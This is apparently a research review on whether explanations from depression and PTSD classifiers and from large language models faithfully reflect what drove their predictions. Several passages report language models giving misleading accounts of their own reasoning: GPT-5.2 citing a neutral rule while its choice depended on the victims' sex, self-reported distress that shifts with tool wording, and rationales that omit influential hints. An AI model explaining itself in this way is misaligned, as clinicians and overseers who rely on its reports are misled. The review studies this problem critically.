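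*Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection* (Islam, Haque and colleagues, 2026) applied LIME to the combined vote of four transformers. It checked the highlights by deleting the top-ranked words, and by repeating LIME to see whether the same words came top, with a target overlap of at least 0.60. Only the deletions test faithfulness, because repeating LIME shows just whether its random choices affect the ranking. In the network study, LIME's top three features overlapped by 0.97 between runs, although the formula fitted badly every time.

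### Predicting from the span alone

A select-then-predict system builds the link into its design. Jain and colleagues call their version FRESH, and it has three parts:

1. A support model learns to classify full texts, and a method such as attention scores how important each word was to it.
2. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage.
3. A separate predictor learns to classify from these extracts alone.

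The scores in the first part don't have to be faithful, because the support model's label does not affect the result. If the extractor passes on only "barely slept" and the predictor returns "positive", the predictor cannot have used "breakup". Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five datasets, including film reviews and medical abstracts but no depression data. It predicted better than earlier systems that trained the extractor and the predictor together.

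The guarantee covers only the predictor. The extractor processes the whole post, and the span it selects may depend on anything in it. For example, an extractor could pass on "barely slept" when the post contains "breakup", and "football" when it doesn't. The label then depends on "breakup", even though that word never appears in the span. A tester would have to edit the full post and rerun both parts to detect this. The guarantee also doesn't establish which words within the span mattered, and FRESH's spans covered 30% of the text for film reviews.

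*From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2026) describes a depression system that has a similar structure but lacks the guarantee. It uses data from eRisk, a series of shared tasks based on people's Reddit histories. A language model quotes first-person passages that express a BDI-II symptom, and a program discards any quotation that isn't in the post. The same language model then scores each symptom from 0 to 3. It receives both the passages and the complete posts they came from, so other words in those posts can affect the score.

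Their results also show that the number of extracted passages influenced the scorer's predictions. When the scorer received every extracted passage, the number of passages correlated at about 0.48 to 0.51 with the severity it predicted, but at only 0.02 to 0.03 with the severity users reported. Someone who complained of tiredness in twenty posts tended to get a higher score than someone who complained in two, but a reader of the quotations would have attributed the score to their content. Giving the scorer a smaller, less repetitive selection raised exact agreement with the users' own answers by 1.9 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the year of the data.

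### A label and a quotation from the same model

Sharan Narang and colleagues devised WT5, short for "Why, T5?", a format in which one text-to-text model writes a label and an explanation together. Bao and colleagues used it for their single T5 model. The input starts with "explain symptom post:". The model writes its label and then quotes sentences such as "I absolutely hate myself", each preceded by "explanation:".

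The same network produces the label and the quotation, so the features that led to the label may also guide the quotation, but training does not ensure this. The model learns what to quote from sentences that people marked as evidence of a symptom. If it labels a post positive because of "breakup" but quotes "barely slept", the output still counts as correct in training. Overlap scores and expert judgement would not reveal this mismatch, but word insertion or counterfactual edits could.

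### A separate explainer

In Bao and colleagues' two-model systems, the T5 explainer receives only posts that the classifier has labelled positive. It therefore has the post and its positive label, but no information about why the classifier chose that label.

Suppose classifier A responds only to "breakup" and classifier B only to "barely slept". Both label the invented post positive, so the explainer receives the same input and, if it is deterministic, returns the same quotation. If it quotes "barely slept", the explanation is true of B and false of A. The quotation would also be the same if a coin toss had produced the positive label. Better training can make the explainer quote more relevant symptoms, but the explainer would still have no information about which words the classifier used.

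Bao and colleagues paired one explainer with three classifiers, and its overlap with the human-marked sentences was 0.54 for all three on their combined dataset. So the quality of the quotations had little to do with which classifier they supposedly explained. Such an explainer is still useful for finding sentences that a clinician should read, but presenting those sentences as the classifier's reasons would be misleading.

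LIME also runs after the classifier, but it can distinguish A from B because it queries the classifier on altered versions of the post. A separate explainer would need similar information, such as the classifier's probabilities for those altered versions.

### An adversarial test of attention on eRisk

Researchers have argued about whether attention weights are explanations. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed in 2019 that very different weights could often produce a similar prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that their method treated the attention layer as independent of the rest of the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to give similar predictions with different weights.

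Amini and Kosseim (2025), in *From Posts to Predictions*, applied a test of this kind to depression and three other conditions. Their classifier labels Reddit users as at risk or not. It uses DisorBERT, a transformer adapted to social media and mental-health language, to turn each post into a vector e. A small network gives each post a score l, and the classifier converts the scores into weights and averages the vectors:

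weight of post i = exp(lᵢ) / sum of exp(lⱼ) over all the user's posts

user vector = sum of weightᵢ × eᵢ

A final layer turns the user vector into a probability. DisorBERT encodes each post separately, so a post's vector contains nothing from the user's other posts. The post weights therefore avoid the main objection to word-level attention, and a post with a weight near zero can hardly affect the probability. The weights still don't show which words within a post mattered.

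For depression, Amini and Kosseim trained the classifier on 1,707 users and tested it on 1,400, of whom 98 were at risk. It identified 82% of the at-risk users, and 73% of the users it flagged were at risk. They then trained a second model, the adversary, to match the first model's probabilities while distributing its attention as differently as possible. If the adversary succeeds at both, different attention weights can produce the same predictions, so the original weights are poor explanations.

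The measure of success is called AtteFa, for "attention faithfulness":

AtteFa = average over users of min(|yₐ − y_b| / D, 1)

Here y_b is the original model's probability for a user and yₐ is the adversary's. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention weights, divided by its maximum of about 0.693. It is 0 if the weights are identical and 1 if the models put their weight on entirely different posts. If the original gives a user 0.90, the adversary gives 0.45, and D is 0.90, the user's value is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.50. If the adversary gave 0.88 instead, the value would be 0.02. A higher score is supposed to mean more faithful attention.

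The 2025 paper prints the adversary's training objective as |yₐ − y_b| plus D. Training minimises this total, so adding D would reward similar weights. *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?* (Amini and Kosseim, 2022), which introduced the measure, subtracts D instead. The 2025 results fit the subtraction, since the weights ended up almost as different as possible.

For depression, AtteFa was 0.497 when the adversary started from random values and 0.487 when it started as a copy of the trained classifier. The average difference in probability was about 0.46 in both cases, and D averaged 0.94. The scores for anorexia, self-harm and gambling were also close to 0.5, except for one gambling score of 0.731.

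### Does 0.49 mean high faithfulness?

Amini and Kosseim interpret these scores as evidence of high faithfulness, because the adversary's predictions got much worse when it attended to other posts. They also infer that at most about 10% of a user's posts are informative. They base this on their 2022 experiments with artificial texts, which contained a fixed number of positive or negative words, with the word "something" everywhere else. Texts with ten of these informative words produced a score of about 0.5.

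The 2022 results do not support such a specific conclusion:

| Informative words in each text | AtteFa, words encoded separately | AtteFa, words encoded in context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.815 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.509 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.499 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.503 | 0.001 |
| 25% of the text | 0.272 | 0.001 |
| 50% of the text | 0.198 | 0.001 |

The middle column is the fair comparison for depression because the 2025 classifier encodes posts separately. Two, five and ten informative words all gave about 0.5, so the score does not distinguish these cases. The 0.272 is the average of nine runs with 25% informative words, of which five scored between 0.47 and 0.50 and four scored almost zero. A score near 0.5 can therefore occur even when a quarter of the text is informative.

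Those nine runs also show that training the adversary is unreliable. In four of them, training produced different attention weights that reproduced the original predictions almost perfectly. In the other five, it failed on the same task, although a solution existed. For depression, Amini and Kosseim report only two runs, one from each starting point. Both failed, which is weak evidence that no alternative weights would work.

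A simpler explanation for a score of 0.5 than faithful attention is that the adversary gives every text the same label. In the artificial texts with two, five or ten informative words, its F1 score was always either 0.000 or 0.662, as one would expect from such a model on a balanced dataset. If it gives every text a probability of 0.3 while the original model is nearly certain and correct, their predictions differ by about 0.7 on the positive half and 0.3 on the negative half, for an average of 0.5. Any other constant would give the same average. With D close to 1, AtteFa is then about 0.5, whether or not the attention weights are faithful.

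The adversaries' failure is more striking because the depression data are far from balanced. The precision and recall figures imply that the original model flagged about 109 of the 1,400 test users. An adversary that gave everyone a probability near zero would agree with it on the other 92%. If the original's probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, this adversary would bring AtteFa down to about 0.08, however it distributed its attention. The two adversaries did worse than even this trivial solution, differing from the original by 0.46 on average.

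Amini and Kosseim warned that training might settle on a poor solution because changing the attention is easier than matching the predictions. They started one adversary from the trained classifier to avoid this, but they describe the resulting models as similar to random predictors. The scores near 0.49 are best read as failed attempts at imitation. A better adversary might succeed, so these scores are not evidence of either high or low faithfulness.

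The choice of checkpoints adds further uncertainty. Amini and Kosseim used the test users to decide when to stop training both models and which checkpoints to keep. They also set the classifier's decision threshold to maximise its F1 score on these users. They acknowledge that a fair comparison requires unseen test data, so the classifier's second place among the eRisk depression systems probably overstates its performance. The threshold does not affect AtteFa, which uses probabilities, but it affects their other test.

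### Removing the most heavily weighted posts

In that other test, Amini and Kosseim removed each user's posts one at a time, starting with the most heavily weighted, until the label changed from "at risk" to "not at risk". For depression, the median user's label changed after 1.04% of their posts were removed, which is about five posts for someone with 500. The average was 4.92%. Removing more posts did not change the label back, except briefly for two users.

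This is better evidence for the weights than AtteFa because it tests the original classifier directly. It would be stronger with a control that removed the same number of random posts from the same users. A user just above the probability threshold might lose the "at risk" label after almost any small change, and Amini and Kosseim chose that threshold on the test data. Users labelled "not at risk" always kept their label, but this can't replace the control, because the removed posts were the ones most likely to get them labelled "at risk". The result makes it plausible that a few heavily weighted posts determine most positive labels, but it doesn't show how much better than chance the weights are at identifying those posts.

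### Making a model attend to more sentences

In *Explainable Depression Detection using Masked Hard Instance Mining*, Prakrankamanant, Watanabe and Chuangsuwanich (2025) tried to improve the highlights by changing the model. They worried that an interview classifier might rely on one mention of suicide and ignore sentences about poor sleep that a clinician would also want to see.

They started with the Dual Encoder, a model that encodes the parts of an interview in two ways and uses attention to combine them into a predicted symptom score. They first trained this model normally. They then trained a second one while hiding some of the sentences that had received the most attention from the first, along with some randomly chosen others, so it had to learn from the rest. Once trained, the second model scores new interviews with nothing hidden.

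They tested the method on interviews with 84 Thai patients, whom clinicians had rated on the Hamilton scale, a 17-item depression measure. For the item on depressed mood, a human expert had also marked which answers were relevant. Recall@k is the share of these marked answers that appear in the top k% of the model's ranking. A random ranking would score about k%, which gives a useful baseline:

| Top share of sentences | Random ranking, expected | Dual Encoder | With hard instance mining | Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted |
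|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

The original model's attention was hardly better than chance at finding the marked answers, and the new method did modestly better. Gemini did best on short lists but selected too few sentences to do well on long ones.

These figures measure clinical agreement, not faithfulness. Gemini's short lists matched the expert's choices best, although its average error in predicting the item was about twice that of the new model (0.65 compared with 0.33). In one interview, the original model's three most heavily weighted sentences included "Using this application is a little difficult". If the model did rely on that sentence, the highlight faithfully explained a bad prediction method. The new model highlighted sentences about sadness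 and avoiding people. It may have learned to use better evidence, or its attention may only have moved to more convincing sentences.

Prakrankamanant and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the sentences with the most attention and measuring how much the prediction error grew, with randomly removed sentences as a control. The error grew most for the new model, both for the total Hamilton score and for the PHQ-8 item on low mood in DAIC-WOZ, a collection of English interviews. This favours the new model's highlights, but error is an indirect measure of influence. If a patient's true score is 10 and the prediction moves from 8 to 12, removing the sentences had a large effect but the error is still 2. The change in the model's prediction would be a better measure. The test also compares two different models, and one may be more sensitive to any missing text.

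The predictions improved a little on some measures. For the total Hamilton score, the root mean square error, which penalises large errors most, fell from 3.54 to 3.15, but the mean absolute error rose from 2.47 to 2.52. On DAIC-WOZ, the root mean square error fell from 0.733 to 0.717. The method seems to lose little accuracy, but its effect on faithfulness is uncertain. The Dual Encoder also mixes information between neighbouring parts of the interview before it applies attention, so the weight on one sentence may partly reflect the sentences around it.

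### Evidence that lies outside the quotation

Other deletion experiments test how depression models depend on their input, but not whether their explanations are faithful. *DepressionAgent* (2026) describes a system that combines text, audio and video. Masking explicit depression-related terms lowered the share of at-risk people the system found from 93.67% to 88.98%, and removing the whole sentences that contained these terms lowered it to 82.65%. The system evidently used such sentences but did not depend on them completely. The developers chose what to delete by its subject rather than by what the system cited, so the results do not show whether the passages it cites in a particular case are the ones that affected its decision.

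Some influences on a classifier can't be highlighted because they lie outside the text that the system searches for quotations. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained some models only on participants' answers and others only on the interviewer's questions. On a set of Italian interviews, a transformer trained only on the questions reached an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for one trained only on the answers. On DAIC-WOZ, the question-only transformer did slightly better on the development data (0.73 compared with 0.71) but clearly worse on the test data (0.53 compared with 0.68).

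A second type of model, whose word scores Watawana and colleagues could inspect, relied on a few recurring interviewer questions. In the English interviews, one was "Do you still go to therapy now?" An interviewer is more likely to ask this after someone has mentioned treatment, so the question itself is a clue to the participant's label. If a classifier reads both speakers but its explanation contains only the participant's words, the explanation cannot show that the question led to the label. Removing the interviewer's questions and running the classifier again can test for this.

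## Do written explanations show what the model used?

A written explanation can report influences that highlighting a patient's words cannot show. For example, if an interviewer's question about therapy led a classifier to a positive label, the model could write that. But it could also write about insomnia when insomnia had no effect on the label. How much the explanation could reveal about what influenced the label depends on when the model writes it and whose rationales it learned from.

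### Before the label, after it, or learned from another writer

Reasoning that a model writes before its label becomes part of the text from which it computes the label, so the label can depend on it. *LIFT* (2025) describes a way to measure this dependence for a single step of the reasoning. Applied to a depression classifier, the formula is:

dependence on a step = log p(label, given the post and the reasoning) − log p(label, given the post and the reasoning with that step changed)

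Suppose the model writes "The writer barely sleeps" and then gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.90. If a tester changes the sentence to "The writer sleeps well" and the probability falls to 0.30, the result is log(0.90 / 0.30), or about 1.10 with natural logarithms. If the change doesn't affect the probability, the result is 0.

Reasoning written before the label contains, at best, the steps that produced the label. Even a high faithfulness score doesn't show why the model wrote those steps. For example, a classifier that reacts to the word "breakup" might write about sleep because a sentence about sleep fits a positive label. The label would then depend on that sentence, but the word "breakup" would be the unstated reason for both.

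When a model writes its rationale after the label, the rationale can at best accurately report what influenced the label. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) call this accuracy "explanatory faithfulness" in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They use "causal faithfulness" to mean that a label depends on the reasoning that comes before it.

Developers can also train a model to reproduce rationales that people or another model wrote. This training rewards the model for imitating those rationales, so its explanations are faithful only where the classifier relies on the same evidence. If the original rationales cited insomnia whenever a post mentioned bad sleep, the model will learn to cite insomnia too, even if its labels depend on mentions of breakups.

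### Checking a rationale against the patient's words

A study of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) shows how accurate such text can be about a patient. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) used 11 language models to estimate PTSD severity from the recorded interviews of 1,437 people in a health programme for World Trade Center responders. They compared the estimates with each person's answers to the PTSD Checklist, a 17-item questionnaire scored from 17 to 85.

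The study examined the rationales that LLaMA-3.1-70B wrote while scoring 50 of the transcripts. GPT-5 split these rationales into 359 claims, about seven per transcript. One claim, for example, was that a person mentioned memory and concentration problems, which could be related to PTSD. Three trained graduate students checked whether the patient's words supported each claim and whether the model's inference was correct.

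| Question | Majority verdict | Rejected by at least one annotator | Average agreement between two annotators | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the patient's words support the claim? | Yes for 95.3% (88.9% directly mentioned, 6.4% inferred); no for 3.6% | 9.2% | 94.8% | 0.424 |
| Is the inference correct? | Yes for 88.6%; no for 11.4% | 18.9% | 90.9% | 0.575 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It is only moderate here because the annotators accepted nearly every claim, so they would often have agreed by chance. Chance agreement works out to about 91% on support and 79% on inference. The annotators therefore agreed much less reliably about which claims were bad than the raw percentages suggest. Kaliosis and colleagues dropped a third question, about whether the model had judged the severity too high or too low, which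 had an alpha of 0.038.

With about seven claims per transcript, an error rate of 11.4% per claim means an average of 0.8 incorrect inferences per rationale, although some rationales may have had several and others none.

Kaliosis and colleagues call this an analysis of faithfulness, but neither question concerns what led the model to its score. Suppose a patient says that loud noises set him off, and the model mentions this before estimating a score of 45. The claim is grounded, but the model might have estimated 45 without the remark, because of the gloomy tone of the interview or a mention of medication. Checking claims one at a time also can't reveal a reason that the rationale leaves out.

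The study's results show that the prompt affected the scores. The prompt for the annotated rationales included the fact that the interviews were about life after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When LLaMA-3.1-70B predicted the total score directly, adding this context lowered its average error from 11.02 to 9.66 points. Adding a note about how scores are usually distributed lowered it to 7.80. The transcripts were the same, so the prompt must have changed many of the scores. A rationale containing only claims about the patient would omit this influence, even if every claim were accurate.

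The rationales came before the scores, so the researchers could have tested them by editing a claim and checking whether the score changed. They acknowledge that their study does not address how the models made their predictions.

The high rate of grounded claims probably carries over to depression interviews, which contain similar material. Short posts are harder to explain because they contain few direct statements about symptoms, and the model has to infer more. Inference was the less reliable part of the rationales even with interviews that averaged seven and a half minutes.

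### What expert ratings measure

In other studies, experts rate the whole explanation. *Generating Medically-Informed Explanations for Depression Detection using LLMs* (Chen and Lin, 2025) describes LLM-MTD, a language model that labels Reddit posts and explains its positive labels. To label a post, it combines its internal vectors for the words into one vector and converts that into a probability of depression. If the label is positive, the same model is then prompted to explain it using medical knowledge.

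Chen and Lin trained the model on labelled posts and on reference explanations for the positive ones, using a combined loss:

total loss = λ × classification loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

The classification loss compares the predicted label with the true one, and the explanation loss compares the generated text with the reference. Neither loss measures whether the text matches what influenced the label. Training on explanations raised the F1 score from 0.807 to 0.820, so it may have helped the network learn better features, but this doesn't show that the explanations describe those features.

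Three annotators with a background in psychology rated the explanations for 100 posts that the model had correctly labelled positive. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages were 4.5 for relevance, 4.2 for completeness and 4.6 for medical accuracy. A simple rule-based system, which listed depression-related keywords and a sentiment score, received 3.2, 2.8 and 3.0.

As with a separate explainer, these ratings would be the same if the same labels had come from a program that responds only to breakups. The ratings therefore measure plausibility and some clinical agreement, not faithfulness. A list of keywords could be a perfectly faithful explanation of a classifier that counts keywords, and annotators would presumably still rate it about 3.

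Chen and Lin also left out the posts that the classifier got wrong. Clinicians most need to know the real reason for a prediction when it is a false alarm, which is also when a persuasive explanation could do the most harm.

The same limit applies to *MLlm-DR* (2025), in which clinical experts fully agreed with 77% of the rationales on one set of depression interviews and 64% on another. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) reasonably proposes treating such results as evidence that a model can generate rationales, which is useful in itself, but not that it can explain decisions.

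### PIFU and the attempt to add a faithfulness score

In *PIFU*, Priyadarshana, Senanayake and Liang propose a framework in which twelve psychologists and psychiatrists rate 200 explanations of posts about depression and anxiety for consistency, reliability and professionalism. These ratings are used to score plausibility, informativeness and utility, but not faithfulness.

For faithfulness, Priyadarshana and colleagues start from a sensible principle: an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to a different prediction from the one it is meant to explain. Their formula measures something else. It takes the importance of each input word to the classifier, once with the explanation added to the input and once without it, and calculates the distance between the two sets of scores:

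D = √(sum over words of (importance with explanation − importance without explanation)²)

If D exceeds a threshold, the explanation counts as unfaithful, because it has altered how the model decides.

Suppose a classifier gives "breakup" an importance of 0.6, "slept" 0.2 and "football" 0.1. Adding the explanation "The writer reports insomnia" changes these to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, so D is √(0.09 + 0.09), or 0.42. This is above a threshold of 0.2, so the explanation is correctly judged unfaithful. But adding the true explanation "The writer mentions a breakup" might raise the importance of "breakup" to 0.9 and leave the others unchanged. D would then be 0.3, and this explanation would also be judged unfaithful. An irrelevant sentence about the weather would be judged faithful if the classifier ignored it, because D would be 0.

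A more direct version of the test would give an observer the explanation and ask them to predict the classifier's labels for edited posts. Asking which label the classifier chose for the original post would be too easy, because the examples in the PIFU prompt begin "This example shows signs of depression because". Any explanation with this opening reveals the label, whatever reasons follow.

PIFU's design makes faithfulness harder to achieve. General language models such as Mistral-7B generate the explanations, and smaller models such as DisorBERT then classify the posts using both the posts and the explanations as input. The explanation can therefore influence the label, but the model that generates it has no information about how the classifier works. PIFU is a theoretical proposal, so it is useful for symptom classification because it separates the scores, not because of any result.

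### Evidence that models can explain themselves

The best evidence in favour of written explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues, whose simulatability test measured how well five language models, acting as observers, could predict a model's answers to related inputs. The explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to normalised gains of 11% to 37%. The inputs were short descriptions based on seven datasets, which covered topics including heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income and moral dilemmas.

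Comparing a model's own explanations with those of other models is especially relevant to borrowed rationales. Models in the GPT-5 family had a normalised gain of 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. Across the five families tested, the gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with a model's own explanations, so another model's explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain from its own.

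Most of the benefit therefore doesn't require the model to have special knowledge of itself. Large models probably weigh medical facts in similar ways, so one model's explanation often fits another model. For the same reason, a rationale written by another model may be roughly right about a depression classifier that uses ordinary evidence. It would fail on a classifier that had learned to react to mentions of breakups, which is the kind of problem explanations are most needed to reveal.

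Mayne and colleagues also found that 15.1% of explanations from the smallest Qwen 3 model led all five observers to the wrong prediction, compared with 5.8% to 8.8% for the larger commercial and open models they tested. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of steering it into four women. It explained that it avoided intervening when the numbers were equal. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered the car into the men, which showed that its answer depended on the victims' sex, a factor the explanation did not mention.

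A depression classifier could make the same kind of error if it cited poor sleep as the reason for a label but would have labelled the same complaint differently for a man. A tester would have to swap the writer's sex to find out. In the breast cancer data, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in radiation therapy, but no more common than usual when they differed in the degree of malignancy, the most influential feature. Explanations may therefore be reliable about only some symptoms, so testers need to check each symptom separately.

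The gain averaged 42.8% on the diabetes data and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, so its size for symptom classification is hard to predict. The patient descriptions also listed a few named features, which a model can easily mention. A post's tone, spelling or length can influence a classifier, but an ordinary rationale is unlikely to mention these. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more informative explanations, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models, so newer models won't necessarily do better.

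### Self-reports that change with the wording

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, found a weakness in another kind of self-report. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, and with each action they had to rate their own state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). One tool was described as resetting the model's "internal processing state" but had no effect on the task. If the ratings tracked progress on the task, using this tool should not have changed them.

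The ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points immediately after the models used it. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect:

| Model | Change after the "reset" tool | Change after the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Szeider concludes that all four models failed, but the difference from the neutral tool was not statistically significant for GPT-5.1 and was borderline for Grok 4. In a further experiment, telling the models to ignore the tool's language did not remove the effect for Gemini or Grok. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a comparison.

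The models may have written whatever suited the description of the tool, which would make their reports unfaithful. But the reports would be accurate if the description changed the models' internal processing, as a placebo can change how much pain a patient feels. Szeider's data are consistent with both explanations, and under either one the ratings are poor evidence of how the task was going.

This applies only loosely to symptom classification, because a report of distress is different from a reason for a label. It applies more directly to statements such as "I am highly confident that this post shows depression." A tester could add a message saying that the system has just completed a calibration and see whether the stated confidence rises. If it rises while the label's probability and the accuracy on known cases stay the same, the message caused the increase.

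### The argument that current tests do not suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the problem lies partly in the tests. Tests that edit the input rest on three assumptions, which they take from Jacovi and Goldberg:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar.
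- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that large language models break these assumptions because their answers vary between runs, depend on trivial wording details and may come from background knowledge instead of the input.

Mayne and colleagues measured how much random variation in a model's answers limits the score. They ran two of their models repeatedly and calculated how well an observer could do by always predicting the most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, the normalised gain could have reached 77.8%, but the explanations achieved only 35.6%, so random variation doesn't account for most of the shortfall. It matters even less for a fine-tuned classifier such as DisorBERT, which normally returns the same probability each time it is given the same post.

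Assuming that symptoms contribute independently to the label is a more serious problem for depression, because either of two symptoms may be enough for a positive label, as in the LIME example. A tester can check for this by removing the two symptoms separately and then together.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that models can report their reasons at all, because models generate explanations by the same process as answers and have no separate access to that process. Mayne and colleagues found a small but consistent advantage for a model's own explanations, which is evidence against the strongest form of this claim. The advantage appeared even in the Gemma 3 models, which wrote no hidden reasoning that their explanations could have drawn on.

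The PTSD study supports their point that asking for an explanation can change the decision. Instructing the models to think step by step reduced the average error of the largest LLaMA model from 13.80 to 11.35 points but raised that of the 70B version from 10.95 to 11.59. A classifier tested with explanations switched on may therefore perform differently when used without them.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest instead that people evaluate self-explanations as arguments. A clinician could use a rationale to find relevant passages and then form an independent judgement. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, similarly separates utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, from faithfulness and plausibility. But Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so even when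 a rationale is useful, the clinician still needs better tests of whether it describes the classifier.

### Training models to disclose what influenced them

Cheah and colleagues tried to improve explanations by training two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on questions about everyday situations and about whether one sentence follows from another. They inserted either a random word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A," into each question. The model gave its answer and then explained it. The researchers rewarded explanations that mentioned the insertion when it had changed the answer, and explanations that left it out when it had not.

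The table shows the correlation between influence and mention, where 1 is a perfect match. In every row, training and testing used the same kind of insertion.

| Insertion and model | Familiar tasks, before → after | New tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Random word, Llama | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random word, Qwen | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Opinion, Llama | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
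| Opinion, Qwen | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

Training clearly helped on familiar tasks. Cheah and colleagues say it also transferred effectively to new tasks, but only one of the four results supports this well. Both models still scored close to zero for random words.

Training on one kind of insertion also did little to improve results on the other. On familiar tasks, the largest gain was Llama's, from 0.048 to 0.178. The paper's text reports the 0.178 for a model trained on random words and tested on opinions, but its results table reports it for a model trained on opinions and tested on random words.

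In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the models only to predict whether an insertion would change their answer. For random words, the correlation between Qwen's predictions and the real effects rose from 0.24 to 0.55 on familiar tasks. The trained models' explanations still left out the influences they could detect. Training a classifier to predict what affects its answers may therefore not be enough to improve its explanations.

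The gains are also hard to interpret because the records of which insertions changed the models' answers were out of date. Cheah and colleagues made these records before training and never updated them. Training may have changed which insertions had an effect, and part of the improvement could come from decisions shifting to match the old records. The program that detected mentions of an inserted word also searched for forms of that word, so it could miss a paraphrase.

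Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained much larger models on the reasoning that precedes the answer. They rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict how the first would answer a changed question. Some experiments removed a hint from the question, such as a professor's opinion. Others made more general changes, such as asking about "least" instead of "most". On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, training gpt-oss-120b improved the detection of influential hints by 35 percentage points, but improved predictions for the general changes by only 2 points.

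For a symptom classifier, the larger gain is relevant when a prompt includes a sentence like "The referring doctor suspects depression." Training might get the model to disclose that this sentence changed its label, but the model might still rely on it, since Hase and Potts reward disclosure rather than the use of good evidence. The 2-point gain better indicates whether training would help a model report that "breakup" mattered more than "barely slept".

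Hase and Potts also found that the improvement did not extend to hints against an answer. If the prompt said that the doctor doubts the patient is depressed, a model trained on hints in favour of an answer might still produce an explanation that omits the hint's effect. Systems such as LLM-MTD explain only positive labels, so if a hint changed a label from positive to negative, there would be no explanation to check.

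## Which kind is more faithful when both face the same test?

No known study compares quotations and written rationales for the same depression classifier using the same faithfulness test. They are usually tested differently, partly because quotations are easier to score. Bao and colleagues chose quotations partly for this reason. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) notes that free-text explanations may not correspond to measurable evidence in the input. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* measures agreement with clinical reasoning rather than faithfulness.

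The nearest comparisons come from question answering, sentiment analysis and similar tasks. They don't show that either kind is generally more faithful, because the scores depend heavily on how researchers obtained the explanation and on what the test rewards.

### Quotations against rationales in question answering

The closest match is *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, which did not always contain the answer. As the observer in a simulatability test, GPT-5-mini saw a model's answer to one question in each of 1,204 pairs and predicted that model's answer to the other.

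For the extractive explanations, Hong and Roth hid parts of the passage to find which most affected the model's answer. They put the most influential sentence or word into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences." They also had GPT-4o-mini reword this evidence as one fluent sentence. The abstractive explanations were the models' own rationales, written either after the answer or as a chain of thought before it. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the observer's accuracy.

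| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 | Average words (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 36 |
| Influential evidence, reworded | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 31 |
| Rationale after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 26 |
| Chain of thought before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 | 31 |

Quoted sentences helped more than rationales written after the answer, but less than chains of thought written before it. The chains of thought were no longer than the quoted sentences, so length doesn't explain why they helped more.

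Leaked passage content may explain much of this result. The observer's prompt contained both questions and the first answer, but not the passage. Any explanation that repeats part of the passage can therefore help the observer with the second question, even if the model didn't rely on that part. Even a randomly chosen sentence added 4.5 points for Llama 3.

The reworded explanations had the opposite problem, because they could leave out facts from the passage that the observer needed. In one example, the quoted sentence said that a method for reducing heating and cooling dated from 1804 and that Arthur Woolf patented an engine in 1805. The rewording kept only the patent. An observer who could not see the passage would then have had no relevant information if the second question concerned 1804. Some of the drop from 16.9 to 1.7 points therefore probably reflects lost information about the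 passage rather than about the model.

Much of the useful information in chains of thought was also not specific to the model that wrote them. Llama 3's reasoning improved the observer's predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24.0 points and its predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so roughly three quarters of the gain did not depend on information about Llama 3 in particular.

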